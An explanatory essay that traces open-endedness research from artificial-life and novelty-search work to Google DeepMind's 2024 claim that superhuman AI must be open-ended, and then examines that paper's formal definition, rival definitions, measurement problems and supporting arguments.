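# Open-endedness research at Google DeepMind as a route to artificial superintelligence

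## What is open-endedness, and where did the idea come from?

In June 2024, eight Google DeepMind researchers argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any artificial superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended, meaning that it would keep making discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). They added that the ingredients for building such a system were already in place.

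Open-endedness is a property of systems that produce a sequence of artifacts, such as game strategies, virtual worlds, programs or scientific papers. A system is open-ended for a given observer if its artifacts stay novel to that observer and stay learnable, so that studying earlier ones helps the observer make sense of later ones. Biological evolution and human technology are the usual examples.

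### The terms of the claim

A foundation model, such as Google's Gemini, is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, mostly text and images from the internet, and then adapt to many tasks. The training data is a fixed collection of material that people have already made, and Hughes and colleagues doubt that a larger collection would by itself make a model open-ended.

Reinforcement learning needs no such stock. An agent (a program that takes actions) tries things out in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way from little more than the rules. But it had to start from scratch for each game, a limitation that DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) attributes largely to a shortage of varied training tasks.

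An agent of this kind learns only from the tasks it attempts, so it matters a great deal which tasks it gets and in what order. Researchers call this sequence a curriculum, and it is self-generated when the AI system, rather than a person, creates or selects the tasks. The agent also needs an environment to practise in. Programmers can write a simulator by hand or train a world model, which predicts what happens next in an environment from what has happened so far and what the agent does. If the predictions are good enough, the agent can practise in the world model.

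That leaves artificial superhuman intelligence, or ASI. Hughes and colleagues take the term from a scale that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). The scale grades systems by performance and, separately, by generality. A Level 2 system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, Level 3 begins at the 90th percentile and Level 4 at the 99th, and a Level 5 system outperforms every human. Narrow programs can reach the top: the table, which the blog Zbigatron reproduces, gives Level 5 to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and to the chess engine Stockfish. Only a system that is both general and at Level 5 counts as ASI. (The same table puts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at Level 4, although Hughes and colleagues cite the scale when they call AlphaGo narrowly superhuman.)

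*From AGI to ASI*, a later paper by DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a superintelligence as more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans, so a system could outperform every individual person and still not qualify. This stricter definition does little to weaken the 2024 claim. A system that outperformed whole organisations would presumably outperform individuals too, so an argument that applies to the weaker kind of ASI should also apply to the stronger kind.

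### Artificial life

The idea is much older than foundation models. It became common in evolutionary biology and in artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated worlds where digital organisms reproduce, mutate and compete. The organisms have no goal beyond survival and replication. The researchers wanted to recreate natural evolution's ability to keep producing new forms without limit.

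In Tierra, one of the simulated worlds that *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reviews, self-copying programs competed for the resources of a virtual computer, and cycles of parasitism and immunity arose among them. In PolyWorld, simple creatures on a flat plane began to flock and forage without being programmed to. Innovation eventually slowed in both. A third world, Geb, passed a formal test for unbounded evolution but came nowhere near the diversity of nature. Researchers in the field commonly concluded that the worlds needed more lifelike detail.

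Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, drew a different lesson from evolution. Some biologists hold, controversially, that natural selection is not the main force driving organisms towards complexity, and that strong selection can even hinder it by removing every form that departs from a local optimum. On this view, the important fact about evolution is that it keeps producing new forms. Lehman and Stanley reasoned that if this was right, a programmer could reward novelty directly, without simulating an ecosystem. They first described this method, novelty search, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008).

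### Stepping stones and the deceptive maze

Novelty search also addressed a practical problem. Engineers normally guide an automatic search by scoring each candidate on how close it is to the goal. This fails whenever the way to the goal leads through candidates that score badly. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out, so they must first push them further in to get free. They call the intermediate solutions stepping stones, and call an objective deceptive if it steers the search away from them. Woolley (2012), who wrote his dissertation under Stanley, traced the error to the assumption that stepping stones will look more and more like the goal, which they often do not.

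Their main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. The robot senses the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns these readings into movement. An evolutionary algorithm searches for a network that can drive the robot to the goal. It tests a population of networks, lets the best scorers reproduce with small mutations, and repeats. Under the conventional scheme, a network scores higher the closer its robot is to the goal when time runs out. But the maze has dead ends that run close to the goal. Robots that drive into them outscore robots that start along the correct route, which at first leads away from the goal. The algorithm therefore discards networks that could have evolved into a solution.

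Novelty search changes only the score. The algorithm records where each robot ends up and compares that point with the end points of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

A robot gets a low score if it stops where many others have stopped and a high score if it stops where few have. If its score is above a threshold, it also gets a place in the archive. The score doesn't depend on the robot's distance to the goal. The experimenters check whether any robot has reached the goal only so that they know when to stop. Lehman and Stanley tested this scheme, the conventional one and a control with random scores, using the same evolutionary algorithm and settings for all three.

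| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

On the medium maze, novelty search and the search that rewarded closeness to the goal both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, against 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. In a second experiment, with simulated two-legged robots, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further. Early robots fall over, so an objective that rewards distance favours those that fall farthest, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until these run out and the robot has to stay upright to do anything different.

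Lehman and Stanley built the hard maze to be deceptive, so its figures cannot show how common deception is elsewhere. The bottom row of the table matters more for what came later. Once the robot could leave the maze, it could reach endless new places on the empty plane outside without learning anything about walls, and novelty search nearly always failed. Novelty is a useful guide only where something limits what can count as new, as the walls did in the closed maze.

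### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, turned this line of work into a proposal for building general AI. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) wrote that most machine-learning research implicitly follows a manual path, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and someone must later work out how to combine dozens or hundreds of them. He proposed searching instead for an AI-generating algorithm, a comparatively simple process that would itself learn all the pieces and how to combine them.

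Clune gave two main reasons. The first was historical. Engineers spent years designing visual features by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook the hand-designed ones. The second was that evolution, a simple algorithm, produced the human mind. This proves that such a process can work, but not how much computation it needs, and Clune acknowledged that evolution had used unfathomable amounts. For him, the open scientific question was whether researchers could abstract the essential parts and run them on less than a planet-sized computer. He thought, with high uncertainty, that his path was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he expected the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term.

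The proposal has three pillars. The first is to let algorithms search for neural network architectures, and the second is to let them learn the learning rule itself. Researchers had already worked on both for decades. The third is to generate the environments an agent trains in, including how success is defined in each and the order in which the agent encounters them. Clune considered this third pillar the least studied and probably the hardest, and DeepMind's later work on generated worlds addresses it.

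For ambitious aims, Clune preferred an open-ended process that keeps adding new challenges, along with agents that can solve them, to one that simply generates the environments that best raise an agent's intelligence. He expected general intelligence to turn up among the solutions. He saw the same problem with selecting directly for intelligence as in the deceptive maze, but on a larger scale. Nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those with the best IQ test results, because the test gives no signal until something like a child's mind already exists. Similarly, the microwave oven came out of radar research, and a programme that rewarded engineers for ever faster food heaters would not have led to it.

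He and his colleagues had already built a small version, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET. It starts with an easy obstacle course and an agent that learns to cross it. When the agent does well enough, POET copies the course with slight changes and keeps the copy only if it is neither too hard for all the existing agents nor too easy for any of them. POET can also move agents between courses, and in many cases an agent trained on another course got past an obstacle where the course's own agent was stuck.

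POET could vary the ruggedness of the ground, the width of gaps and the height of tree stumps, but its format for describing environments could not express a door, a swimming world or a game of chess. Self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself, has the same limit. An agent that only plays virtual football will never learn to write poetry. Clune calls a format that can describe any possible learning environment *Darwin Complete*, after "Turing complete", the term for a computer that can in principle run any program. He proposed using a neural network to generate the environments, because recurrent networks are Turing complete and so could in theory produce anything from labelled pictures to a three-dimensional world with sound and touch.

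Being able to express every environment doesn't help find the good ones. Clune saw that the space might be too large to search and suggested narrowing it, for instance to worlds that obey ordinary physics. He also didn't know what reward the environment generator should receive. This is the same problem as in the open maze, since a generator that can make anything can also make endless new but useless environments.

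In 2024, Hughes and colleagues proposed a remedy based on foundation models, which Clune had not counted on in his paper. These models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and imagery, and in the process have picked up a good deal about what people find interesting. They can suggest variations on an existing artifact and judge which of them deserve further work. Human data would then constrain the search, as the walls constrained the robot.

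### The team at DeepMind

In July 2021, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team presented XLand, a simulated world with billions of possible games. Training continually adjusted the tasks to the agent's ability. Tim Rocktäschel joined DeepMind in May 2022 as leader of the similarly named Open-Endedness Team, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He had previously led the reinforcement learning team at Facebook AI Research's London laboratory.

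It is unclear how far the new team grew out of the old one, but people from both worked together on a 2023 paper about AdA, an agent that adapts quickly to unfamiliar tasks. The names listed in the bibliography dblp include Jakob Bauer, Nathalie Bradley-Schmieg and Jakub Sygnowski from the XLand group, as well as Rocktäschel, Edward Hughes, Jack Parker-Holder and Feryal Behbahani. The last four signed the claim a year later with Michael Dennis, Aditi Mavalankar, Yuge Shi and Tom Schaul.

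Their backgrounds varied. Hughes had a doctorate in string theory and, according to the LSE, had worked at DeepMind on large-scale reinforcement learning and cooperation between agents. Parker-Holder spent seven years in finance before a doctorate at Oxford, and had interned with Rocktäschel at Facebook, according to a TWIML profile. He also belongs to the laboratory Rocktäschel runs at University College London. Dennis came from AI safety. MATS, a research training programme, notes that he studied under Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and now works on keeping open-ended systems safe and controllable. Air Street Press reports that by March 2026 the team had a new lead, Roberta Raileanu, who had been in the XLand group in 2021 and later worked at Meta. Rocktäschel and Hughes have both since left DeepMind.

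In the abstract of his 2025 conference keynote, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, Rocktäschel credits Stanley, Lehman and Clune with pioneering open-endedness in AI. In an earlier talk at Cambridge, *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, he divided the research into agents that set themselves problems, world models that give agents endless places to learn, and language models that improve themselves.

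## How does the 2024 paper define an open-ended system?

Hughes and colleagues measure novelty by how badly an observer predicts what a system will produce. They also require the observer's predictions to improve with study, which is meant to exclude systems that are unpredictable only because they are random. Lehman and Stanley had measured novelty as the distance between the points where their robots stopped. That works in a maze, but there is no obvious distance between two scientific papers or two ways of playing Go.

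### The two conditions

A system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and an observer O watches them. After seeing t artifacts, the observer has a statistical model that can predict any later one. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures the error in the observer's prediction at time t of the artifact at time T. Artifacts may be partly random, so the conditions use the expected loss E[ℓ(t, T)], the average over many identical copies of the system.

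The system is novel to the observer if:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: freeze the observer's model at any moment and pick any future artifact, and a less predictable one always lies further ahead.

The system is learnable if:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

So an observer who has seen more of the sequence always predicts a given later artifact better. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if both conditions hold.

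The novelty condition requires only that artifacts become less and less predictable from what the observer had learned by a fixed point in the past. They need not become more surprising at the moment they appear, because by then the observer has learned from all the earlier ones. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) makes this clearer by giving the observer an explicit predictive state, which stays fixed in the test for novelty.

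Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a research laboratory. The artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student at another laboratory. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder and modern particle physics harder still. But reading the earlier work makes the later work easier to follow. The observer should be, in the words of the artificial-life researcher Lisa Soros, "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

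### Televisions, aircraft and an encyclopedia

A television that shows only random noise is the standard problem for any measure of novelty, because nobody can predict the next frame. Hughes and colleagues answer that the observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, and novelty ends once there is nothing left to discover. Under their formal condition, which is stricter, the television never counts as novel, because an observer with a frozen model finds a frame a minute away no harder to predict than the next one.

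Now suppose someone with a remote control keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch surprises the observer, who can't use the earlier channels to predict the next one. Watching longer doesn't generally improve the predictions, so the system is not learnable.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse watching a system that designs aircraft may find every design new but cannot learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both new and instructive, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien understands the designs but finds nothing new in them.

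Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia in order of difficulty will keep finding less predictable articles, and earlier articles will help with later ones. Learnability eventually fails because the reader starts to forget. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, however many articles they have read. If the reader keeps to a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty fails first, because the articles run out.

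Hughes and colleagues handle such limits by giving each observer a time horizon τ. A system is finitely open-ended if the conditions hold up to τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold for every τ. They put the horizon of the agent AdA at about one month of training, after which its novelty starts to level off. Taken literally, the finite definition needs a small correction, because the last artifact before the horizon can't be followed by a less predictable one within it.

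The observer may also be part of the system. When a system uses its own observations to improve itself, the 2024 paper calls the internal judge a proxy observer. AlphaGo, which learned by playing against itself, is one example of such a system. A language model that picks interesting tasks for an agent could also serve as a proxy for the human observer outside the system.

The definition depends on the observer, but once someone has chosen an observer and a loss, whether a system is open-ended is a matter of fact. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent more interesting ones and credit the system with those.

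### The same idea in bits

An appendix restates the definition in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, using patterns found in the history of earlier artifacts. Novelty now means that, for a fixed history, some later artifact always needs a longer code. Learnability means that a longer history always shortens the code for a given artifact. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

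The code may discard detail, as photo compression does, if the error stays below a threshold. To avoid depending on one threshold, they consider the whole rate-distortion curve, which gives the fewest bits needed for each tolerated level of error. For a broadly open-ended system, this curve should be higher for artifacts further in the future and lower as the history grows. They leave open whether this should hold at every level of error or only on average.

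### A random walk passes the test

The conditions exclude the noisy television, but other processes that nobody would call creative still meet them. The calculations below are not in the paper.

A random walk is open-ended under this definition. A point moves along a line by independent random steps with mean 0 and variance 1, and each artifact is the point's position. The best forecast of any future position is the current one, and its expected squared error is the number of steps in between, T − t. The loss therefore grows as the observer forecasts further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more of the walk, so both conditions hold.

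A process can meet the paper's novelty condition while only fluctuating around a fixed level. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, and each hour's deviation is about 0.71 times the previous one plus fresh noise, scaled so that the long-run variance is 1. The best forecast made at hour t for hour T then has an expected squared error of 1 − 0.5^(T − t), which stays below 1 but always increases with T.

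| Expected squared error (own calculation) | Random walk | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at t = 10 for T = 11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Forecast at t = 10 for T = 20 | 10 | 0.999 |
| Forecast at t = 10 for T = 30 | 20 | 0.999999 |
| Forecast at t = 15 for T = 20 | 5 | 0.969 |

The room also satisfies both conditions, although its temperature always stays in the same narrow range. The novelty condition requires only that some later loss be larger, and the increases can shrink towards zero. Requiring the loss to grow without limit would exclude the room but not the random walk. Using compressed length as the loss doesn't exclude the walk either, because its position takes about half a bit more to encode each time the forecast distance doubles.

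Hughes and colleagues can reply that their definition leaves interestingness to the observer's choice of loss. The interesting features of an artifact are the ones the observer decides are worth learning about. For example, a student reading a paper pays attention to a method that gives better results and ignores the font. Similarly, an observer who finds the random walk's position uninteresting can ignore it and predict only the size and direction of each step. The expected squared error is then 1 for every forecast, whenever the observer makes it, so the walk fails both conditions.

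This reply works only if the observer has the right loss. The observer must choose the loss without knowledge of the system, and an investor has good reason to care about the level of a share price, which may move much like a random walk. A loss on steps doesn't exclude every dull process either, since a process whose steps themselves drift at random also meets the two conditions. For any numerical feature the observer wants to predict, there is a process in which that feature drifts at random. The choice of loss therefore has to rule out dull systems, as the word "interesting" did in older definitions, but the two conditions don't specify how to choose it.

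Two other suggestions in the paper's appendices handle the random walk better. One is to subtract from the loss an estimate of the irreducible randomness, the part that no amount of learning could remove. For an observer who knows how the walk works, that is the whole loss, so subtracting it leaves zero everywhere and the walk fails both conditions. But nobody knows how much of the surprise in a series of scientific papers is due to chance.

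The other suggestion is a version of learnability that Hughes and colleagues call weaker and more practical. It drops the average and requires only that the probability of a later forecast being no better than an earlier one stay below some small number δ. For a random walk with normally distributed steps, the forecast made at t = 15 for T = 20 is no better than the one made at t = 10 in 35 per cent of cases. If the later forecast is made at t = 11, after only one more step, the figure is 45 per cent. The walk therefore fails the condition for any small δ. A good research laboratory might fail it too, because reading one more paper will seldom give a student a 90 per cent chance of making a better guess about a much later one.

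### Rival definitions

Ten years earlier, Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, had looked at how a system works and not at how its products appear to an observer. They proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary process must meet:

1. Individuals must pass some non-trivial test, the minimal criterion, before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways to pass it, as the evolution of trees made giraffes possible.
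3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The format that describes individuals must put no limit on their size and complexity.

They left open whether the four conditions are sufficient. To test the conditions, they built Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures that can reproduce only if they settle in a place that matches their own colours. Settled creatures become part of the environment, so each new colour gives later creatures new places to settle. When the experimenters removed one of the conditions, evolution stagnated.

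Hughes and colleagues regard learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, and novelty as the counterpart of new opportunities and unlimited complexity. The first comparison is loose, because a minimal criterion requires each individual to accomplish something in its world, whereas a sequence can be learnable even if its artifacts do nothing. Soros and Stanley would exclude a random walk because it has no such criterion to meet. However, their conditions apply only to evolution, not to a laboratory or a single learning agent.

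Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) proposed a much less demanding definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. A process is open-ended if, at any time, it will later generate something the observer considers new, so it must generate infinitely many distinct things. They were mainly interested in agents that pursue a growing set of goals.

They saw that trivial cases qualify as open-ended. An agent whose goal is to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 always has a new goal. So does a vehicle that aims for ever higher speeds while approaching a maximum it never reaches. They suggested that a demanding observer could refuse to call such goals new, or that the process might have to generate new kinds of goal. The 2024 definition handles counting more simply, because once the observer has worked out the rule, it predicts every number perfectly and nothing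 is novel. The definition has the same advantage with white noise, where a naive observer could call every frame new.

Neither definition requires that anything improve. Sigaud and colleagues called this the main limitation of their own definition. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, objected to both definitions because an agent may keep generating novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that helps it perform better. They proposed measuring how much useful information an agent must have to earn its rewards.

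Their setting is the bandit, a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts θ about the environment. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an action A must carry to earn at least ρ on average:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all actions A with expected reward of at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action reveals about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

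Most textbook bandit problems fail this test. With ten slot machines, specifying the best one takes at most about 3.3 bits, so an agent soon has all the information it could use. A problem with infinitely many machines also fails if their payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

Zhu and Van Roy also constructed an environment that passes, which amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden payoff drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent may turn on any finite number of switches and receives the total of their payoffs, plus noise. Only about one switch in six has a positive payoff, so the agent has to learn which ones to use. Zhu and Van Roy proved that an agent can succeed by gradually widening the part of the row it considers. An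 agent that considers only a fixed part soon runs out of useful things to learn, while one that considers the whole row at once turns on far too many untested switches.

This definition avoids the problem of vanishing increases because it measures information rather than the size of the reward. The switches example is still open-ended when the rewards are only 0 or 1. But the definition covers only bandits, where actions do not change the environment. It also requires the agent to widen its search on a suitable schedule. And it does not capture interestingness, since an endless row of switches is useful to learn about but about as monotonous as a random walk.

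### Can anyone measure it?

Sigaud and colleagues pointed out that nobody can watch a system forever to see whether it keeps producing new things. They suggested plotting the total number of new goals over time and extrapolating. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps growing, even logarithmically, rather than approaching a constant, but the two curves can look alike for a long time.

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham raised a deeper doubt about measuring open-endedness, which Hughes and colleagues explicitly reject. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), the pair want researchers to study the mechanisms behind open-endedness, not simply try to quantify it. They do not oppose all measurement. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024)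 describes Stepney and Hickinbotham's study of an arms race between parasites and their hosts in an artificial chemistry. They began with general measures of evolutionary activity, then devised special ones for the innovations they found, and argued that any study of open-endedness will need both steps.

This conflicts with the rule that the observer must fix the loss in advance. If a system produces a kind of thing nobody foresaw, a loss chosen beforehand may not measure the feature that makes it new. If researchers choose the loss afterwards, they can find open-endedness wherever they like. A very general loss, such as the error in predicting every detail, avoids both problems but also counts irrelevant details, such as the font of the research paper. Hughes and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed standard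 measure.

For practical use, Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people to rate artifacts for novelty and learnability, asking a language model to do so, or training a model to predict the artifacts and recording its errors. Of these, recording the errors comes closest to the definition. Recent work on systems that include language models has mostly used simpler scores:

- *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares each frame of a simulation with earlier frames, using a network that represents images as lists of numbers. A less familiar frame earns a higher "open-endedness score".
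- *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) follows 15 language models through 30 generations of evolutionary search. The novelty of a solution is its distance from the nearest earlier one, and each type of problem needs its own way of measuring distance.
- *EvoGens* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for research ideas. Novelty levelled off after the first round, while diversity kept growing by smaller and smaller amounts.

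The distance scores closely resemble the one Lehman and Stanley used in the maze. They include no equivalent of learnability, so they cannot distinguish a productive system from one that changes aimlessly.

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, places language-model agents on a grid, where they must find food, can reproduce and eventually die. They can leave written notes for other agents to read and revise. A second language model, which cannot affect the world, rates each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes and traces which ones the note builds on. Most notes scored 0, but one of the first, "Hello, I'm alive!", scored 5 because there were almost no earlier notes to compare it with.

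When food was plentiful, 1.06 per cent of notes were highly novel, against 0.21 per cent in the standard world, where food was scarce. But the longest chains of notes that built on one another averaged 102 links, against 175 in the standard world, and the notes were less complex. The researchers concluded that novelty alone is not enough and that ideas must also persist and accumulate. Part of the difference may be due to how long the populations survived. Those with plentiful food lasted only 419 time steps on average, against 1,671 in the standard world, which left less time for long chains to form and for notes to become repetitive. The complexity scores are averages over whole runs, so they cannot show whether complexity was still rising at the end.

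A chain of borrowed ideas is evidence that the agents learned from earlier notes, but it doesn't test whether an observer who has read those notes can better predict the next one. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) comes closer to measuring learning. One model, the Creator, produces an output, and another, the Appraiser, receives a small, fixed amount of training on it. The reward is the resulting fall in the Appraiser's loss. A familiar output earns little because the loss is already low, and pure noise earns little because so little training doesn't help. But the fall in loss shows how quickly the Appraiser learns that one output, whereas the 2024 definition requires that studying earlier artifacts make later ones easier to predict.

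## Why would superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

The word "essential" in the title of the 2024 paper can mean two things. One is that any ASI, however developers built it, would keep producing things that are new to people and that people can learn from. The other is that developers should train AI in an open-ended way, because ever larger collections of existing human data will not be enough to build an ASI. The first claim could be true and the second false, since ordinary training on a huge dataset might produce a superintelligence that turned out to be open-ended once it started work.

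### From superhuman ability to open-endedness

Step by step, the argument that Hughes and colleagues make is roughly this:

1. By definition, an ASI does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an ASI must be better at that too.
3. New knowledge comes from conjecture and test. A system has to propose explanations, try to refute them against some source of evidence, and refine the ones that survive.
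4. A model of a fixed dataset cannot stay novel to an observer who has modelled the same data.
5. Nobody can efficiently collect in advance the data from which a model could learn to be open-ended.

The definition of ASI and the remark about human invention support the claim about what an ASI would be like, while the two points about data support the claim about how to build one. Conjecture and test links the two claims because it describes how discovery works and also provides a method for training.

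A superhuman AI has to be open-ended only if sustained discovery is one of the tasks at which it must surpass humans. A machine that never changes could still answer any question better than any expert, and outperform everyone at medical diagnosis, engineering and chess. But if people keep asking it the same mix of questions, its answers next year will be no harder to predict than its answers tomorrow, so it fails the novelty condition. Hughes and colleagues could reply that such a machine isn't superhuman at research, where each result changes what is worth asking next, and that a good laboratory would eventually overtake it. That seems right, but it makes the claim nearly true by definition, because counting sustained discovery among the tasks builds much of open-endedness into the meaning of ASI.

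Human invention is also collective, and no individual sustains it for centuries. A system could outperform every living scientist and still fall short of science as a whole. Genewein and colleagues narrow this gap by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large organisations.

Learnability is harder to derive. Hughes and colleagues note in an appendix that an average Go player eventually stops learning from AlphaZero because its style becomes too strange to draw lessons from. An ASI might leave everyone in that position. It would then be superhuman but not open-ended for human observers, which contradicts the claim as stated. Hughes and colleagues consider such a system unsafe and not very useful, and think nobody should build it. Learnability is therefore a requirement for an ASI worth having, not for every ASI. The claim would hold if the observer were more capable, such as the ASI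 itself, but people might then learn nothing from the system.

Open-endedness does not guarantee superhuman ability either. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a system can keep making discoveries and still leave large areas unexplored.

They take the idea of conjecture and test from the physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Karl Popper's philosophy of science. In a 2025 talk, Hughes proposed a "Popperian AI" in which language models suggest falsifiable theories, write experiments to test them and use the results to improve, according to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025). The evidence could come from a laboratory, a computer program or a proof checker. The idea doesn't require the system to choose its own questions.

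### What a fixed dataset leaves out

A foundation model trained on fixed data has learned that data, so the data must be learnable. An observer who studied the same data could eventually learn it too, and would then find nothing new in the model's output except random variation, as with the noisy television. People can't study that much text, so a model may look open-ended to them as long as the subject is broad enough.

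This argument uses a much stronger observer than the AlphaGo example does. Hughes and colleagues judge AlphaGo by what human experts can predict, but foundation models by what someone who had absorbed the entire training set could predict. They point out that an equally well-informed observer of Go, who already knew perfect play, would find nothing new in AlphaZero either.

Learning a body of data also doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from it. Someone who has mastered every mathematics textbook knows the axioms of arithmetic but can't say which open conjectures follow from them, because working that out takes an enormous amount of computation. A model trained on those textbooks could still surprise that person if it computed for long enough.

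Hughes and colleagues concede part of this. Developers retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with people and the world, so the data isn't really fixed. A model's output also depends on its context, the text it is working from. They write that a model could in principle keep recombining ideas in its context endlessly, provided that an external measure of validity separated the good combinations from the bad.

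Reasoning models, which appeared a few months later, come close to this description. They write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, often on problems where a program can check the answer and so provide the external measure of validity. Whether these models confirm the argument or are an exception to it depends on how much weight one gives the concession.

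A dataset sufficient for ASI is possible in principle, because everything an ASI was trained on would add up to one. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone could feasibly gather it in advance. It would have to show how ideas and inventions develop, which people seldom record neatly or completely. What counts as new also depends on what the observer has already seen, so the data would have to change as the observer learned. They conclude that the fastest path to ASI is to create the data along the way, as scientists do. This is much weaker than claiming that open-endedness is essential, since it leaves room for a slower path.

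They sketch four overlapping routes from today's foundation models to open-ended ones, and thought that only a few steps might remain:

- Reinforcement learning lets an agent shape its own experience. The difficulty is knowing what to explore. In Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, a language model draws up the curriculum and the agent saves verified skills for reuse, with no change to the model's weights.
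- In self-improvement, a model generates its own hypotheses and training examples, checks them with tools such as search engines and code interpreters, and learns from the results. It needs a way of judging its own work that scales as it gets better.
- Task generation aims to keep tasks difficult but learnable for an agent as it improves, a challenge some researchers call the "problem problem". The web could supply such tasks, and so could world models like Genie.
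- Evolutionary algorithms can use language models to vary and select prompts or programs.

Together, these routes include almost anything a developer might do with a model after its initial training on human data, so the claim about how to build ASI is hard to refute. If ordinary reinforcement learning on a list of mathematics problems counts as a step towards open-endedness, nearly every AI company has been taking such steps since 2024.

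### The era of experience

In April 2025, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, reached a similar conclusion without using the concept of open-endedness. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they argued that imitating people can make an AI broadly competent but probably not superhuman in many important fields. They thought that developers had already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon would. New theorems and technologies are also missing from human data.

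They wanted agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, because synthetic data from any fixed procedure would soon be too easy for an improving agent, whereas experience gets richer as the agent gets better. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

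Silver and Sutton also argue from history that an agent which only imitates human reasoning cannot discover which of its inherited assumptions are false. An agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by experimenting in the real world.

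This supports Hughes and colleagues on fixed data and on the need for tests, but the two papers differ most over human judgement. Silver and Sutton argue that if a person scores an agent's proposal before anyone tries it, the agent can never learn a strategy that the person underrates. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from measured results, such as exam scores for a tutoring agent or tensile strength for one that designs materials. People can still provide such rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good, as long as they judge the result and not the recipe. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, want foundation models to apply human ideas of what is interesting during the search.

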